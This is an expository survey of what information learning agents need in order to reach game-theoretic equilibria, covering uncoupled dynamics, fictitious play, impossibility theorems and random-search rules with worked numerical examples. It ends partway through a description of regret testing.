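# What Agents Must Know to Reach an Equilibrium: Information Requirements of Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems

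## What is an equilibrium, and what can an agent know about the game?

An equilibrium is a state of play in which no agent, whether a person, a firm or a computer program, can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Much of game theory is about which equilibria a game has, while research on learning in games studies how agents that start out of equilibrium might reach one when each adjusts from experience and nobody coordinates them. *Learning by Trial and Error* (Young, 2008) gives the example of commuters, who play a game without knowing what it is. Their choices of route jointly determine congestion, and so everyone's journey time, but no commuter knows which routes the others plan to take or how those plans affect his own trip.

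Whether such agents settle down, where they settle, and how fast depend a good deal on what each agent can observe. One small example can introduce most of the vocabulary needed to state this precisely.

### A game with two equilibria

A game consists of a set of agents, the actions available to each, and a payoff function for each. A joint action is the list of actions that all agents take in one round. An agent's payoff function gives its payoff for every possible joint action, so it amounts to a table of numbers. The payoff the agent receives in a round is one entry in that table.

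Suppose two firms must each choose a technical standard, A or B. Standard A is better if both adopt it but nearly worthless to a firm that adopts it alone, while B works tolerably whatever the other firm does. Each cell below gives agent 1's payoff and then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.6 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

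A strategy is a rule for choosing actions. A pure strategy picks one action with certainty, and a mixed strategy picks at random with set probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each agent such that no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. When both agents play A, switching would lower either one's payoff from 0.9 to 0.6, so (A,A) is a pure equilibrium. When both play B, switching would lower either one's payoff from 0.5 to 0.1, so (B,B) is also a pure equilibrium. The pairs (A,B) and (B,A) are not equilibria. At (A,B), agent 1 could raise its payoff from 0.1 to 0.5 by switching to B, and agent 2 could raise its payoff from 0.6 to 0.9 by switching to A.

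There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the other agent plays A with probability p, then A is worth 0.1 + 0.8p on average and B is worth 0.5 + 0.1p. These values are equal when p = 4/7. When both agents play A with that probability, neither can do better by changing its own probability, and each gets about 0.56 on average.

Games often have several equilibria, which limits what the concept can predict. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, gives the example of two people who want to meet at some intersection in Manhattan, where every intersection is an equilibrium. One way to rank equilibria is by welfare, the sum of all agents' payoffs. Welfare is 1.8 at (A,A), about 1.1 in the mixed equilibrium and 1.0 at (B,B). The sum can also be weighted or use transformed payoffs. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium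 Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, allow a designer to sum the logarithms of the payoffs. Maximising this sum is equivalent to maximising the product of the payoffs, which penalises unequal outcomes.

Learners are seldom exactly at an equilibrium, because an agent must try other actions to learn anything new. An ε-equilibrium allows for this. It is a state in which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its strategy alone. If both agents intend A but each plays B as an experiment in one round out of twenty, each earns about 0.847 on average and could earn 0.86 by giving up its own experiments. This is an ε-equilibrium for any ε above roughly 0.013. The definition is useful only when ε is small, because with ε at 0.4 every joint action in the example qualifies.

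A correlated equilibrium relaxes a different part of the definition. It is a probability distribution over joint actions such that an agent told its own action has no reason to deviate from it. Suppose a fair coin selects either (A,A) or (B,B), and each agent is told its action. An agent told to play A can infer that the other was told the same, so it does best to play A. The same reasoning applies to B. Each agent plays A half the time and earns 0.7 on average. If each agent tossed its own coin instead, their actions would differ in half the rounds, and each would earn 0.525 on average and have reason to play B more often. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, but the shared coin example shows that not every correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* (Young, 2007) describes a weaker version, the coarse correlated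 equilibrium, as a distribution that no agent would abandon in advance for one fixed action. With only two actions per agent, the two versions are the same, because committing to A changes what an agent does only when it would have been told to play B.

Regret is how much more an agent would have earned over past rounds by following another fixed rule of behaviour. Suppose that over four rounds agent 1 plays A, A, B, B while agent 2 plays B, A, A, B. Agent 1 collects 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.1. It would have collected 2.2 by always playing B against the same moves, so its regret for not doing so is 0.1, or 0.025 a round. The calculation holds agent 2's moves fixed, although agent 2 might well have responded differently if agent 1 had always played B.

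All of this assumes that every round is the same game. In a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, a state changes over time, and the agents' actions affect both their payoffs and the next state. Agents then care about the sum of future payoffs, with later rounds counting less. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, playing (A,A) forever is worth 9 to each agent and playing (B,B) forever is worth 5. Now suppose that whenever both play A, there is a one-in-ten chance that the market collapses into a state where all payoffs are zero forever. The value of (A,A) drops to about 4.7. An agent that switched to B for good while the other kept playing A would avoid the hazard and collect 6, so (A,A) is no longer an equilibrium. An agent that knew only the payoffs of a single round could not work this out.

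### What an agent can observe

*Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (Talebi, 2013) defines a learning rule as a function that takes as input everything the agent has observed so far and outputs a probability for each of its actions in the next round. In this sense, an agent, whether a person or a program, knows whatever its rule may use as input. Four levels of input recur in the literature, from very detailed to very sparse.

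At one extreme, each agent knows all the payoff functions. It can compute the equilibria before the first round and then only has to guess which one the other agent will aim for. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, point out that if a game has a single equilibrium, a rule that always moves straight towards it will reach it. However, the location of the equilibrium depends on everybody's payoffs. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, add that with so much information one could tailor the rule to each game, which leaves little to learn.

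A more realistic agent knows its own payoff function and sees others' actions, but does not know their payoff functions. A learning rule that uses only this information is called uncoupled. The argument for this restriction is that people can often see what a competitor does but seldom know why. Young (2007) thinks an agent can at most hope to know that the other's payoffs lie within some range. Such an agent can check only whether its own action is a best response. At (A,A), agent 1 knows that switching would lower its payoff from 0.9 to 0.6, but it cannot tell whether agent 2 would gain by switching. As Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) write in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, "no player can, alone, recognize a Nash equilibrium".

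Knowing the type of game can undo the restriction. Roughgarden notes that an agent that knows a game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, can work out the other's payoffs by changing the sign of its own. In the example, knowing that the firms are in symmetric positions would be enough.

The next class of rules uses only the agent's own past actions and received payoffs. These rules are completely uncoupled, and Foster and Young call them radically uncoupled; "payoff-based" means the same. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) still uses this definition, for algorithms meant to maximise welfare. Such an agent does not know its own payoff function or how many others are playing. The subtitle of Foster and Young's paper describes this as learning to play equilibrium "without knowing you have an opponent". If action A gives a payoff of 0.9 one day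 and 0.1 the next, the agent cannot tell whether another agent changed its action or the environment changed.

Full feedback falls between seeing the others' actions and seeing only one's own payoff. After each round, the agent learns what each of its actions would have earned, whereas under payoff-only feedback, also called bandit feedback, it learns only what its chosen action earned. After the joint action (A,B), agent 1 would learn from full feedback that A earned 0.1 and B would have earned 0.5, but would not be told agent 2's action. An agent that knows its payoff function and sees the others' actions can compute full feedback.

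The lowest level of information is a satisfaction signal, one private bit indicating whether an agent's result meets its own standard. If both agents require at least 0.5, both (A,A) and (B,B) satisfy them, but if they require at least 0.7, only (A,A) does.

The table shows what agent 1 would have in hand after a single round in which it played A and agent 2 played B.

| Level of information | What agent 1 sees after the round | What it can work out |
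|---|---|---|
| All payoff functions, and others' actions | Agent 2 played B; the payoffs were 0.1 and 0.6 | Switching alone would gain agent 1 0.4 and agent 2 0.3; (A,A) and (B,B) are the pure equilibria |
| Own payoff function, and others' actions | Agent 2 played B; its own payoff was 0.1 | B would have paid 0.5; nothing about whether agent 2 wants to move |
| Own received payoffs | 0.1 | A paid 0.1 this time; nothing about B, or about whether there is another agent |
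| Satisfaction signal, standard 0.5 | "Not satisfied" | A fell short this time, by an unknown amount |

Agents at any of these levels may or may not be able to exchange messages. They might communicate with neighbours in a network, or report to a coordinator, a central party that collects messages and sends back anything from one bit to a full recommendation. In the design of Kiremitci and colleagues, each agent observes the state of a Markov game and its own payoffs, and broadcasts one bit per round, "content" or "discontent". Unlike a satisfaction signal, which an agent receives privately about its own result, these broadcasts let each agent learn about the others. An agent may send "content" only if it could not gain more than its tolerance by switching, so at (A,B), with zero tolerance and accurate estimates, both would send "discontent". When all agents send "content", they have confirmed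 an equilibrium that none could have recognised alone.

### What "reaching equilibrium" can mean

Claims that a rule "learns" or "finds" an equilibrium vary widely in strength. In the strongest sense, play converges. For pure equilibria, Hart and Mas-Colell's 2006 definition is that, with probability one, the agents play an equilibrium in every round from some round on. In a mixed equilibrium, the agents' actions keep varying, so convergence applies to their behaviour, the probabilities with which each agent chooses its actions.

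A weaker claim is that play is near equilibrium most of the time. Foster and Young prove that in two-agent games, behaviour is an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε at every sufficiently late time. Young's 2008 paper defines a property as holding "at least r of the time" if, in almost every run, the share of the first t rounds that have the property never settles below r as t grows. With r at 0.99, the agents may still spend ten rounds in every thousand away from equilibrium forever, and they may return to a different equilibrium from the one they left. This is probably good enough for commuters, but it would not be for two aircraft choosing which side to pass on.

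The weakest of the common claims concerns the time average alone. Take the mixed equilibrium of the example, in which each agent plays A with probability 4/7, and suppose the agents fall into this seven-round cycle:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A | A | A | A | B | B | B |
| Agent 2 | B | B | B | A | A | A | A |

Each agent plays A in exactly four rounds out of seven, so its long-run frequencies match the equilibrium exactly. Yet the two agents mismatch in six rounds of seven and average 0.43 each, less than they would get by always playing (B,B). One of the rules in Hart and Mas-Colell's 2006 paper allows this kind of cycle, because it has agents repeat a cycle as long as each one's frequencies are a near-best reply to the other's. A stricter version of the claim is about how often each joint action occurs, which would reveal the mismatch.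 Even then, as Talebi shows with a simulation of one well-known rule, the long-run frequencies can settle while play over shorter stretches still fluctuates.

Authors also differ on what must converge. Some require only that average payoffs approach those of some equilibrium. Young (2007) considers this very easy to satisfy if equilibria of the repeated game count, because the folk theorem then allows almost any payoffs that give each agent at least what it could guarantee itself, which is 0.5 for each agent in the example.

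### Being in equilibrium and getting there

An older question is what agents would have to know for their choices at a single moment to form a Nash equilibrium. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) begins with a simple answer. If each agent is rational, in the sense that it maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs, and knows its own payoff function and the strategies the others are choosing, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium. This follows directly from the definition, because each agent is doing what is best against what the others are in fact doing.

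The list does not include common knowledge, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Many economists had assumed that equilibrium requires it. Aumann and Brandenburger give an example in which two players, Rowena and Colin, play a game much like the one above, with two matched outcomes, one worth 2 to each player and the other worth 1. In one situation, both choose the poorer outcome, each knows the other's choice, and both are rational, so they are in equilibrium. Yet Rowena believes there is a one-half probability that Colin is a type who acts irrationally.

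Mixed equilibria require agents to know more, because on the modern view agents don't randomize. Each agent picks a definite action, and the probabilities describe the other agent's uncertainty about it, which Aumann and Brandenburger call a conjecture. With two agents, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both agents know both payoff functions, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures. If Colin thinks Rowena might play some action, and he knows her payoff function, her conjecture about him, and that she is rational, then that action must be a best reply to her conjecture. The same holds with the roles reversed.

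With three or more agents, the requirements are much stronger. The conjectures must be common knowledge, and the agents must share a common prior, which means that their beliefs differ only because they have received different information. One reason is that two agents may disagree about what a third will do. Even if they agree, the result can fail because an agent may believe that the choices of two others are correlated. Aumann and Brandenburger show by examples that the result can fail if any of the conditions is dropped. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since agents can always reach an equilibrium by chance while knowing almost nothing.

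Under the simplest of these conditions, an agent knows its own payoff function and the others' strategies, which are exactly the inputs of an uncoupled rule. Hart and Mas-Colell made this comparison in a 2003 paper, whose main theorem is that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game. They concluded that reaching an equilibrium is more demanding than being in one.

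Much of the gap comes from timing. Aumann and Brandenburger's agents know what the others are choosing now, while a learner knows what the others chose last time. Suppose the example starts at (A,B) and each agent plays its best reply to the other's last action. Agent 1 saw B, so it moves to B, and agent 2 saw A, so it moves to A. The new joint action is (B,A), and the same reasoning then takes them back to (A,B). The agents alternate between these two joint actions forever and average 0.35 each, although both know their own payoffs, see every move, and reply optimally to what they saw.

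A little randomness solves the problem in this case. If each agent stays put with probability one half whenever it would otherwise switch actions, then sooner or later only one of them will switch, and the pair will reach an equilibrium and stay there. If agent 2 switches from (A,B), they reach (A,A) and earn 0.9 each. If agent 1 switches instead, they reach (B,B) and earn 0.5 each. The two outcomes are equally likely, and nothing either agent observes along the way makes the better one more likely.

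## Can agents reach a Nash equilibrium if they see others' actions but not their payoffs?

The two firms that alternate forever between (A,B) and (B,A) each reply only to the other's last move. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, each agent replies to the other's whole history. It counts how often the other has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as the probabilities of the other's next move, and plays its best reply to them. The rule is uncoupled because it needs only the other's actions and the agent's own payoff function.

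The agents stop alternating when each responds to the other's full history of play. A is the better reply only if the other agent has played A in more than 4/7 of past rounds. After (A,B), agent 1 has seen one B and plays B, while agent 2 has seen one A and plays A, so the second round is (B,A). Each has now seen the other play A in half the rounds, which is less than 4/7, so both play B in the third round. Each later round of B lowers the observed share of A further, so they stay at (B,B), the equilibrium with the lower payoffs.

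### Where fictitious play converges and where it cycles

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in every two-agent zero-sum game, the frequencies that fictitious play generates converge to the game's equilibria, though the actions themselves need not. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) analyze fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors with one extra action that both agents play only in the first round. After that, both agents play the same action for a long run, then switch to the action that beats it, and keep cycling this way. Each run is three rounds longer than the run of the same action in the previous cycle. The frequencies of rock, paper and scissors approach one third each, yet an opponent who noticed the pattern could win almost every round.

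Convergence can also be very slow. The remaining error can be measured by how much the two agents together could gain by replying optimally to each other's action frequencies. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that after t rounds this gap is at most of order 1/√t, so halving it would take four times as many rounds. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved the conjecture with a game of ten actions per agent in which the gap shrinks only like t^(−1/3). Abernethy and colleagues then proved that no fixed negative power of t bounds the gap in every game. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per agent in which the gap shrinks like t^(−1/k). At k = 8, each agent has 76 actions, and halving the gap takes about 256 times as many rounds.

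Fictitious play also converges in potential games, where a single function of the joint action rises whenever any agent gains by changing its own action. Commuter congestion is the standard example. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) credits this result to Monderer and Shapley and adds that convergence takes exponential time in the worst case. It also cites Miyasawa's 1961 proof of convergence for games with two agents and two actions each, under a particular tie-breaking rule.

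Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can fail to converge. His example can be written as a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss is no worse than a tie: the winner gets 1 and everyone else gets 0. The only equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time. Under fictitious play, each agent plays the action that beats the other's most frequent one. If agent 1 is winning with rock against scissors, agent 2 eventually switches to paper, then agent 1 switches to scissors, agent 2 to rock, and so on through the six joint actions that have a winner. An agent switches only when its opponent's newer action has become more frequent than the opponent's previous favourite, which takes longer every time. The agents play each joint action for about 1.47 times as many rounds as the one before. When they switch, the joint action they leave accounts for nearly a third of all rounds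 so far, so the frequencies never settle.

### Why no smooth uncoupled rule converges in every game

Shapley's example defeats one rule, and it was possible to hope that a better one existed. In 2003 Hart and Mas-Colell ruled out a whole class, without assuming that agents reply well to anything. Their theorem covers rules with these properties:

- Time is continuous. Agent i's probabilities change at the speed ẋᵢ = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ), where x lists everyone's current strategies and uᵢ is the agent's own payoff function.
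- Fᵢ is deterministic and smooth, so a small change in strategies changes the speed only slightly and in proportion.
- The current strategies are the rule's whole state. The agent keeps no other record and has no clock.
- Near an equilibrium, small displacements must die out exponentially.

No rule of this kind converges to equilibrium in every game, even if each game has only one equilibrium and all the games are arbitrarily close to one another. The theorem covers smooth versions of fictitious play if x stands for the average of past play.

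The proof uses a game devised by James Jordan. Three agents sit in a ring, and each chooses heads or tails and wants to differ from the next. Agent i earns aᵢ if it plays heads and the next plays tails, 1 if it plays tails and the next plays heads, and 0 if they match. Jordan set every aᵢ to 1, while Hart and Mas-Colell allow any values close to 1. Three agents in a ring cannot all differ from their neighbours, so there is no pure equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, every agent is indifferent between heads and tails.

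Let xᵢ be the probability that agent i plays heads. Agent 3, whose next neighbour is agent 1, is indifferent when a₃(1 − x₁) = x₁, which gives x₁ = a₃/(1 + a₃). Agent 1's equilibrium probability therefore depends on agent 3's payoffs, not on its own payoffs. If a₃ rises from 1 to 1.1, the equilibrium value of x₁ rises from 0.5 to about 0.524, while x₂ and x₃ stay at 0.5.

In the altered game, agent 1's rule must keep it still at (0.524, 0.5, 0.5), because that point is the equilibrium. Agent 1 cannot see a₃, and its own payoff function is the same in Jordan's game, so its rule must also keep it still at that point in Jordan's game. The same argument works for every value of x₁ near 0.5, since some value of a₃ makes (x₁, 0.5, 0.5) the equilibrium. So in Jordan's game, when the other two agents are at 0.5, agent 1 does not move even if it is slightly away from 0.5. *Stinespring's Dilation,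 Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) explains that an agent cannot distinguish its game from nearby games whose equilibria require it to be somewhere else, and extends the argument to games in which strategies are quantum states.

The Jacobian matrix describes how strongly each agent's speed responds to a small displacement of each agent's probability. Its diagonal entries are the agents' responses to their own displacements, which are zero for all three agents by the argument above. The eigenvalues of the matrix determine whether small displacements grow or shrink, and all displacements die out only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. But the eigenvalues of any matrix sum to the sum of its diagonal entries, which here is zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts. Since the conditions exclude real parts of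 zero, at least one real part is positive.

Hart and Mas-Colell show that in Jordan's game agent 1 cannot react to agent 3's displacement either, so each agent reacts only to the next one in the ring, with strengths c, d and e. The eigenvalues are then the three cube roots of cde. In gradient play, each agent raises the probability of whichever action currently earns more, at a speed of half the payoff difference. Here c, d and e all equal −1, so the eigenvalues are −1 and roughly 0.5 ± 0.87i. The complex pair makes a small displacement spiral outward, growing by about 65 per cent per unit of time.

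The result does not depend on mixed equilibria. In Hart and Mas-Colell's other example, two agents each choose a point in a disk, and near the centre each wants to be at twice the other's position. In the only equilibrium, both are at the centre, and each strictly prefers that choice to any other. By the same reasoning as before, an uncoupled rule must draw each agent towards its best reply whenever the other holds still. Near the centre, each agent then moves towards a point twice as far out as the other, so the centre is unstable.

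### Adding a forecast

The theorem assumes that a rule's only state is the current strategies. Shamma and Arslan found in 2005 that a little extra internal state is enough to make play converge in Jordan's game. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study such rules, which they call higher-order. In the simplest one, an agent keeps a running record z of what each action earns, which lags slightly behind the actual payoffs p according to ż = r(p − z). Since r(p − z) approximates how fast payoffs are changing, p + γr(p − z) is a forecast of payoffs γ units of time ahead. The agent applies its ordinary rule to this forecast and needs only full feedback.

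In Jordan's game, this makes play spiral toward the equilibrium instead of away from it. With gradient play, a fast record and a forecast one unit of time ahead, the unstable eigenvalues change from 0.5 ± 0.87i to −0.5 ± 0.87i, so displacements shrink as fast as they previously grew.

Toonsi and Shamma prove that if an equilibrium is isolated and completely mixed, meaning that every agent gives every action a positive probability, then some higher-order rule converges to it from nearby starting points. The rule still converges if the payoffs change slightly. Their 2023 proof covers games made up of two-agent interactions. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2026) extends it to finite games in general, under a mild regularity condition. Neither result shows what happens when play starts far from the equilibrium.

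But no single rule works for all games. If all payoffs in Jordan's game are multiplied by 0.4, the one-unit forecast becomes too short and play spirals outward again. The 2023 paper proves that every higher-order version of gradient play fails in some rescaled game of this type. The later paper constructs two games that differ in who interacts with whom. Any higher-order rule that is stable at the mixed equilibrium of one game is unstable at that of the other. Whoever selects the rule must therefore know something about everyone's payoffs, although the agents that follow it need not.

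Some mixed equilibria are hard to justify as goals for learning. Toonsi and Shamma show that, in coordination games like that of the two firms, a higher-order rule can hold the agents at the mixed equilibrium only if the rule is internally unstable, meaning that an agent's internal record would diverge even if its payoffs hardly varied. They consider such rules unsuitable as models of learning. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) uses a weaker standard, under which play that starts near an equilibrium must stay near it but need not return to it. Uncoupled rules are unstable in its example of a mixed equilibrium that is not weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that some other outcome is better for everyone. They meet the weaker standard where no such outcome exists.

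### Random search with a memory of two rounds

Another way out is to let agents act at random. They could try actions until they happen to hit an equilibrium and then stop, but no agent can recognise an equilibrium alone. In 2006 Hart and Mas-Colell solved this problem for pure equilibria with a rule that looks back only two rounds:

- If the last two rounds had the same joint action, and the agent's own action was a best reply to the others', it plays that action again.
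- Otherwise, it picks one of its actions at random, all equally likely.

When a joint action repeats, each agent checks whether its own action is a best reply. If all of them are playing best replies, the joint action is an equilibrium and play stays there forever. Otherwise, at least one agent randomises and the search resumes. From any point, there is some chance that the agents will play an equilibrium twice in a row within three rounds, so with probability one they eventually do. This works in every game that has a pure equilibrium.

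For the two firms, the search lasts ten rounds on average after a mismatch and is equally likely to end at (A,A) or (B,B). Search time rises steeply with the number of agents. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, and if only one is an equilibrium, they would need about a million rounds to play it twice in a row.

Looking back only one round is not enough in general. In this game the only pure equilibrium is (Z,Z).

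| | Agent 2 plays X | Agent 2 plays Y | Agent 2 plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays X** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays Y** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays Z** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose agent 1 is playing a best reply. Agent 2's payoffs, which agent 1 can't see, might make the current joint action the game's only equilibrium, in which case agent 1 must not move. A rule that uses only the current round has the same inputs in that game as in the one in the table, so agent 1 must not move here either. At least one agent is playing a best reply at every joint action in the table, so the two can never switch to Z together. One agent also can't join the other at Z, because an agent facing Z earns 1 whatever it does and so is already playing a best reply. Play that starts at any other joint action therefore never reaches (Z,Z).

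This example depends on ties between payoffs. For two agents without ties, Hart and Mas-Colell show that one round of recall is enough, but with three or more agents it fails in some games even without ties. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) examines how common these failures are among games without ties that have a pure equilibrium and many more agents than actions per agent. In all but an exponentially small share of these games, a sequence of best replies, made by one agent at a time, leads from any joint action that is not an equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. The rule that ended the two firms' alternation, best replies with a fixed chance of staying put, then converges with probability one. This share is calculated over all possible games, so it may be a poor guide to the games that people face. For example, potential games are vanishingly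 rare by the same count, but they describe traffic.

If all equilibria are mixed, agents can search for a repeated block of rounds in the same way. When the last 2K rounds are the same K joint actions played twice, each agent checks whether its action frequencies in the block are close to a best reply to the others' frequencies, and if so it continues the cycle. This rule allows the two firms' seven-round cycle of mismatches. Hart and Mas-Colell fix this by having each agent occasionally and independently repeat an action, which breaks their synchrony.

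They also find that it matters whether agents remember only the last R rounds or have a finite memory they can use as they like. If agents remember only the last R rounds, the probabilities with which they act cannot converge to an approximate equilibrium in every game. In a mixed equilibrium, any particular sequence of R rounds keeps coming up by chance, including one that looks like steady play of a pure equilibrium in another game where the agent's own payoffs are the same. The agent would need to respond differently in the two games, but the last R rounds look the same to it in both. An agent that can use its finite memory as it likes can store the fact that the search is over, together with the frequencies it found, and play them independently from then on.

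These rules are uncoupled, but they hardly resemble learning from experience. Hart and Mas-Colell note that even requiring agents never to play the currently worst action would prevent convergence in Jordan's game. Chance also decides which equilibrium the agents reach, and the method for mixed equilibria favours more mixed ones because more sequences of play match them. With two actions and blocks of ten rounds, only one sequence has an agent playing A throughout, but 252 have it playing A exactly five times.

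### Forming beliefs about the other agent

An agent could instead reason about the others' strategies. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer analysed fully rational Bayesian agents that know their own payoff functions and see others' actions. Each agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the strategies that the others might follow throughout the repeated game. It updates the prior by Bayes' rule after each round and always chooses the strategy that maximises its expected discounted payoff. If the priors are suitable, the agents eventually predict one another accurately, and play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

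No agent's prior may assign zero probability to anything that has a positive probability of happening. A prior meets this condition if it contains a "grain of truth", meaning it puts some positive weight, however small, on the strategies the others are using. Fictitious play can violate the condition, because it is roughly what a Bayesian would do if certain that the other agent draws its actions from a fixed, unknown distribution. In Shapley's game, the other agent actually plays ever longer runs of one action. The prior gives this behaviour no weight, so the agent's predictions never improve.

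It is hard to see how agents could acquire suitable priors. The other agent's actions depend on its payoffs and beliefs, and an uncoupled agent knows neither. Foster and Young made this objection precise in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). They take a game like matching pennies, in which one agent wants the two actions to match and the other wants them to differ, and shift the payoffs by small random amounts. Each agent knows only the shifts in its own payoffs.

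Suppose both agents care only about the current round and predict each other correctly. An agent that is not exactly indifferent between its actions plays one of them for certain. If both agents did this, they would be at a pure equilibrium, but the game has none. So each must mix with exactly the probabilities that make the other indifferent. As in Jordan's game, those probabilities depend on the other agent's payoffs, which the agent cannot see. When the payoffs come from a continuous range, the chance of choosing them exactly is zero. Foster and Young prove that even approximate prediction fails in a positive fraction of rounds, whatever learning rule the agents use. This does not contradict Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but it shows that the theorem's condition can fail for almost all payoffs.

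Foster and Young's own alternative, *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), gives up perfect rationality. Each agent holds a model of the other's behavior and plays nearly a best reply to it. From time to time, the agent statistically tests the model against a sample of the other's actions, and if the test rejects the model, it draws a new one at random. When both models are nearly right, each agent plays nearly a best reply to the other's actual behavior, so they are near an equilibrium and the tests rarely reject. When a model is badly wrong, the test will reject it given a long enough sample.

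With suitable tests, play is near equilibrium most of the time. It does not settle there, because a test will occasionally reject a good model by chance. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that play leaves the neighbourhood of equilibrium infinitely often. But no agent needs a prior that contains the truth. Foster and Young's later method, regret testing, does not even require agents to see others' actions.

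### What remains difficult when everyone's payoffs are known

All the obstacles so far arise because agents cannot see one another's payoffs. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) let the rule depend on the whole game. They require the rule to be deterministic and continuous and to leave agents where they are at every equilibrium. They also require a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that keeps falling until play reaches an equilibrium and is constant on any connected set of equilibria. No rule can satisfy these conditions in the following game.

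| | Agent 2 plays left | Agent 2 plays centre | Agent 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The pure equilibria run in a cycle from (top, left) to (top, right), (middle, right), (middle, centre), (bottom, centre), (bottom, left) and back to (top, left). Each step changes only one agent's action, and every mixture along the way is also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed ring. The space of all pairs of mixed strategies is solid and has no holes. A rule that left the ring in place and drew every other pair towards it would have to shrink this solid onto the ring without tearing it, which is topologically impossible.

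Extra memory helped in Jordan's game, but it does not always help. Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, find a similar ring in a zero-sum game where each agent chooses a point in a cube and payoffs are quadratic. They study local equilibria, points where no small move offers either agent a first-order gain. Because the game is zero-sum, each agent can work out the other's payoffs from its own, so missing payoff information cannot be the cause. The result applies to gradient methods that use momentum or earlier steps, provided their memory settles to a fixed value at equilibrium. It does not apply to rules that are random or discontinuous, or that head for one selected equilibrium.

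The theorem of Milionis and colleagues also doesn't apply to random rules. They remark that jumping to uniformly random points eventually gets arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, though only after exponential time. Their example is also degenerate, since its ring of equilibria exists only because certain payoffs are exactly equal, and almost no games have such ties. They do show that no rule converges to the set of approximate equilibria in some nearby games, which make up a non-negligible share of all games, but this result requires assuming that play stops at every approximate equilibrium.

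*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) describes two families of rules that converge in nondegenerate games. In the simpler one, the rule picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it from the current state of play. Someone must first find that equilibrium, and computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can do this for all games, because the problem is among the hardest in a class called PPAD. The paper shows that computing even a single step of the rule is just as hard. If the step were easy to compute, finding an equilibrium would be easy too, because the step's direction gives a line that contains the equilibrium, and the paper provides an efficient algorithm for finding any equilibrium on a given line.

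Their second family divides the strategy space into regions and directs play within each region towards its own equilibrium. Computing its steps efficiently would also have consequences that most computer scientists consider very unlikely. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of every rule that converges in all games, so that an efficiently computable one would make every problem in PPAD easy to solve. They prove a partial version, for rules whose measure of progress is also easy to compute.

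The general conjecture is open and may be difficult to prove. A rule whose steps are each easy to compute might still need exponentially many steps, so its existence would not directly contradict the hardness of finding equilibria. Biggar and colleagues show that the usual proof method, which treats the rule as a black box and queries it at chosen points, cannot succeed unless PPAD is easy. They believe the conjecture mainly because economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have searched for such a rule for decades without finding one.

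## Can agents reach a Nash equilibrium if they see only their own payoffs?

An agent that sees only its own payoffs cannot check whether it has just played a best reply. It can learn another action's payoff only by playing that action, and by then the other agents may have changed their actions. A workable rule must therefore have agents experiment, but keep their play steady enough that each can learn from its own experiments while the others are also experimenting.

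### Regret testing

Foster and Young found such a rule for two agents in 2006 and named it regret testing. They describe it with hats full of tickets, each ticket naming an action, so that every hat represents a mixed strategy. The rule has four steps:

1. A "day" lasts s rounds. In each round, the agent draws a ticket from its current hat, plays the action on it and puts the ticket back.
2. With a small probability λ, a telephone call distracts the agent during a round. It then ignores the hat and picks an action at random, all equally likely.
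3. At the end of the day, the agent computes its average payoff over the rounds without calls. For each action, it also computes the average payoff over the rounds in which it played that action during a call.
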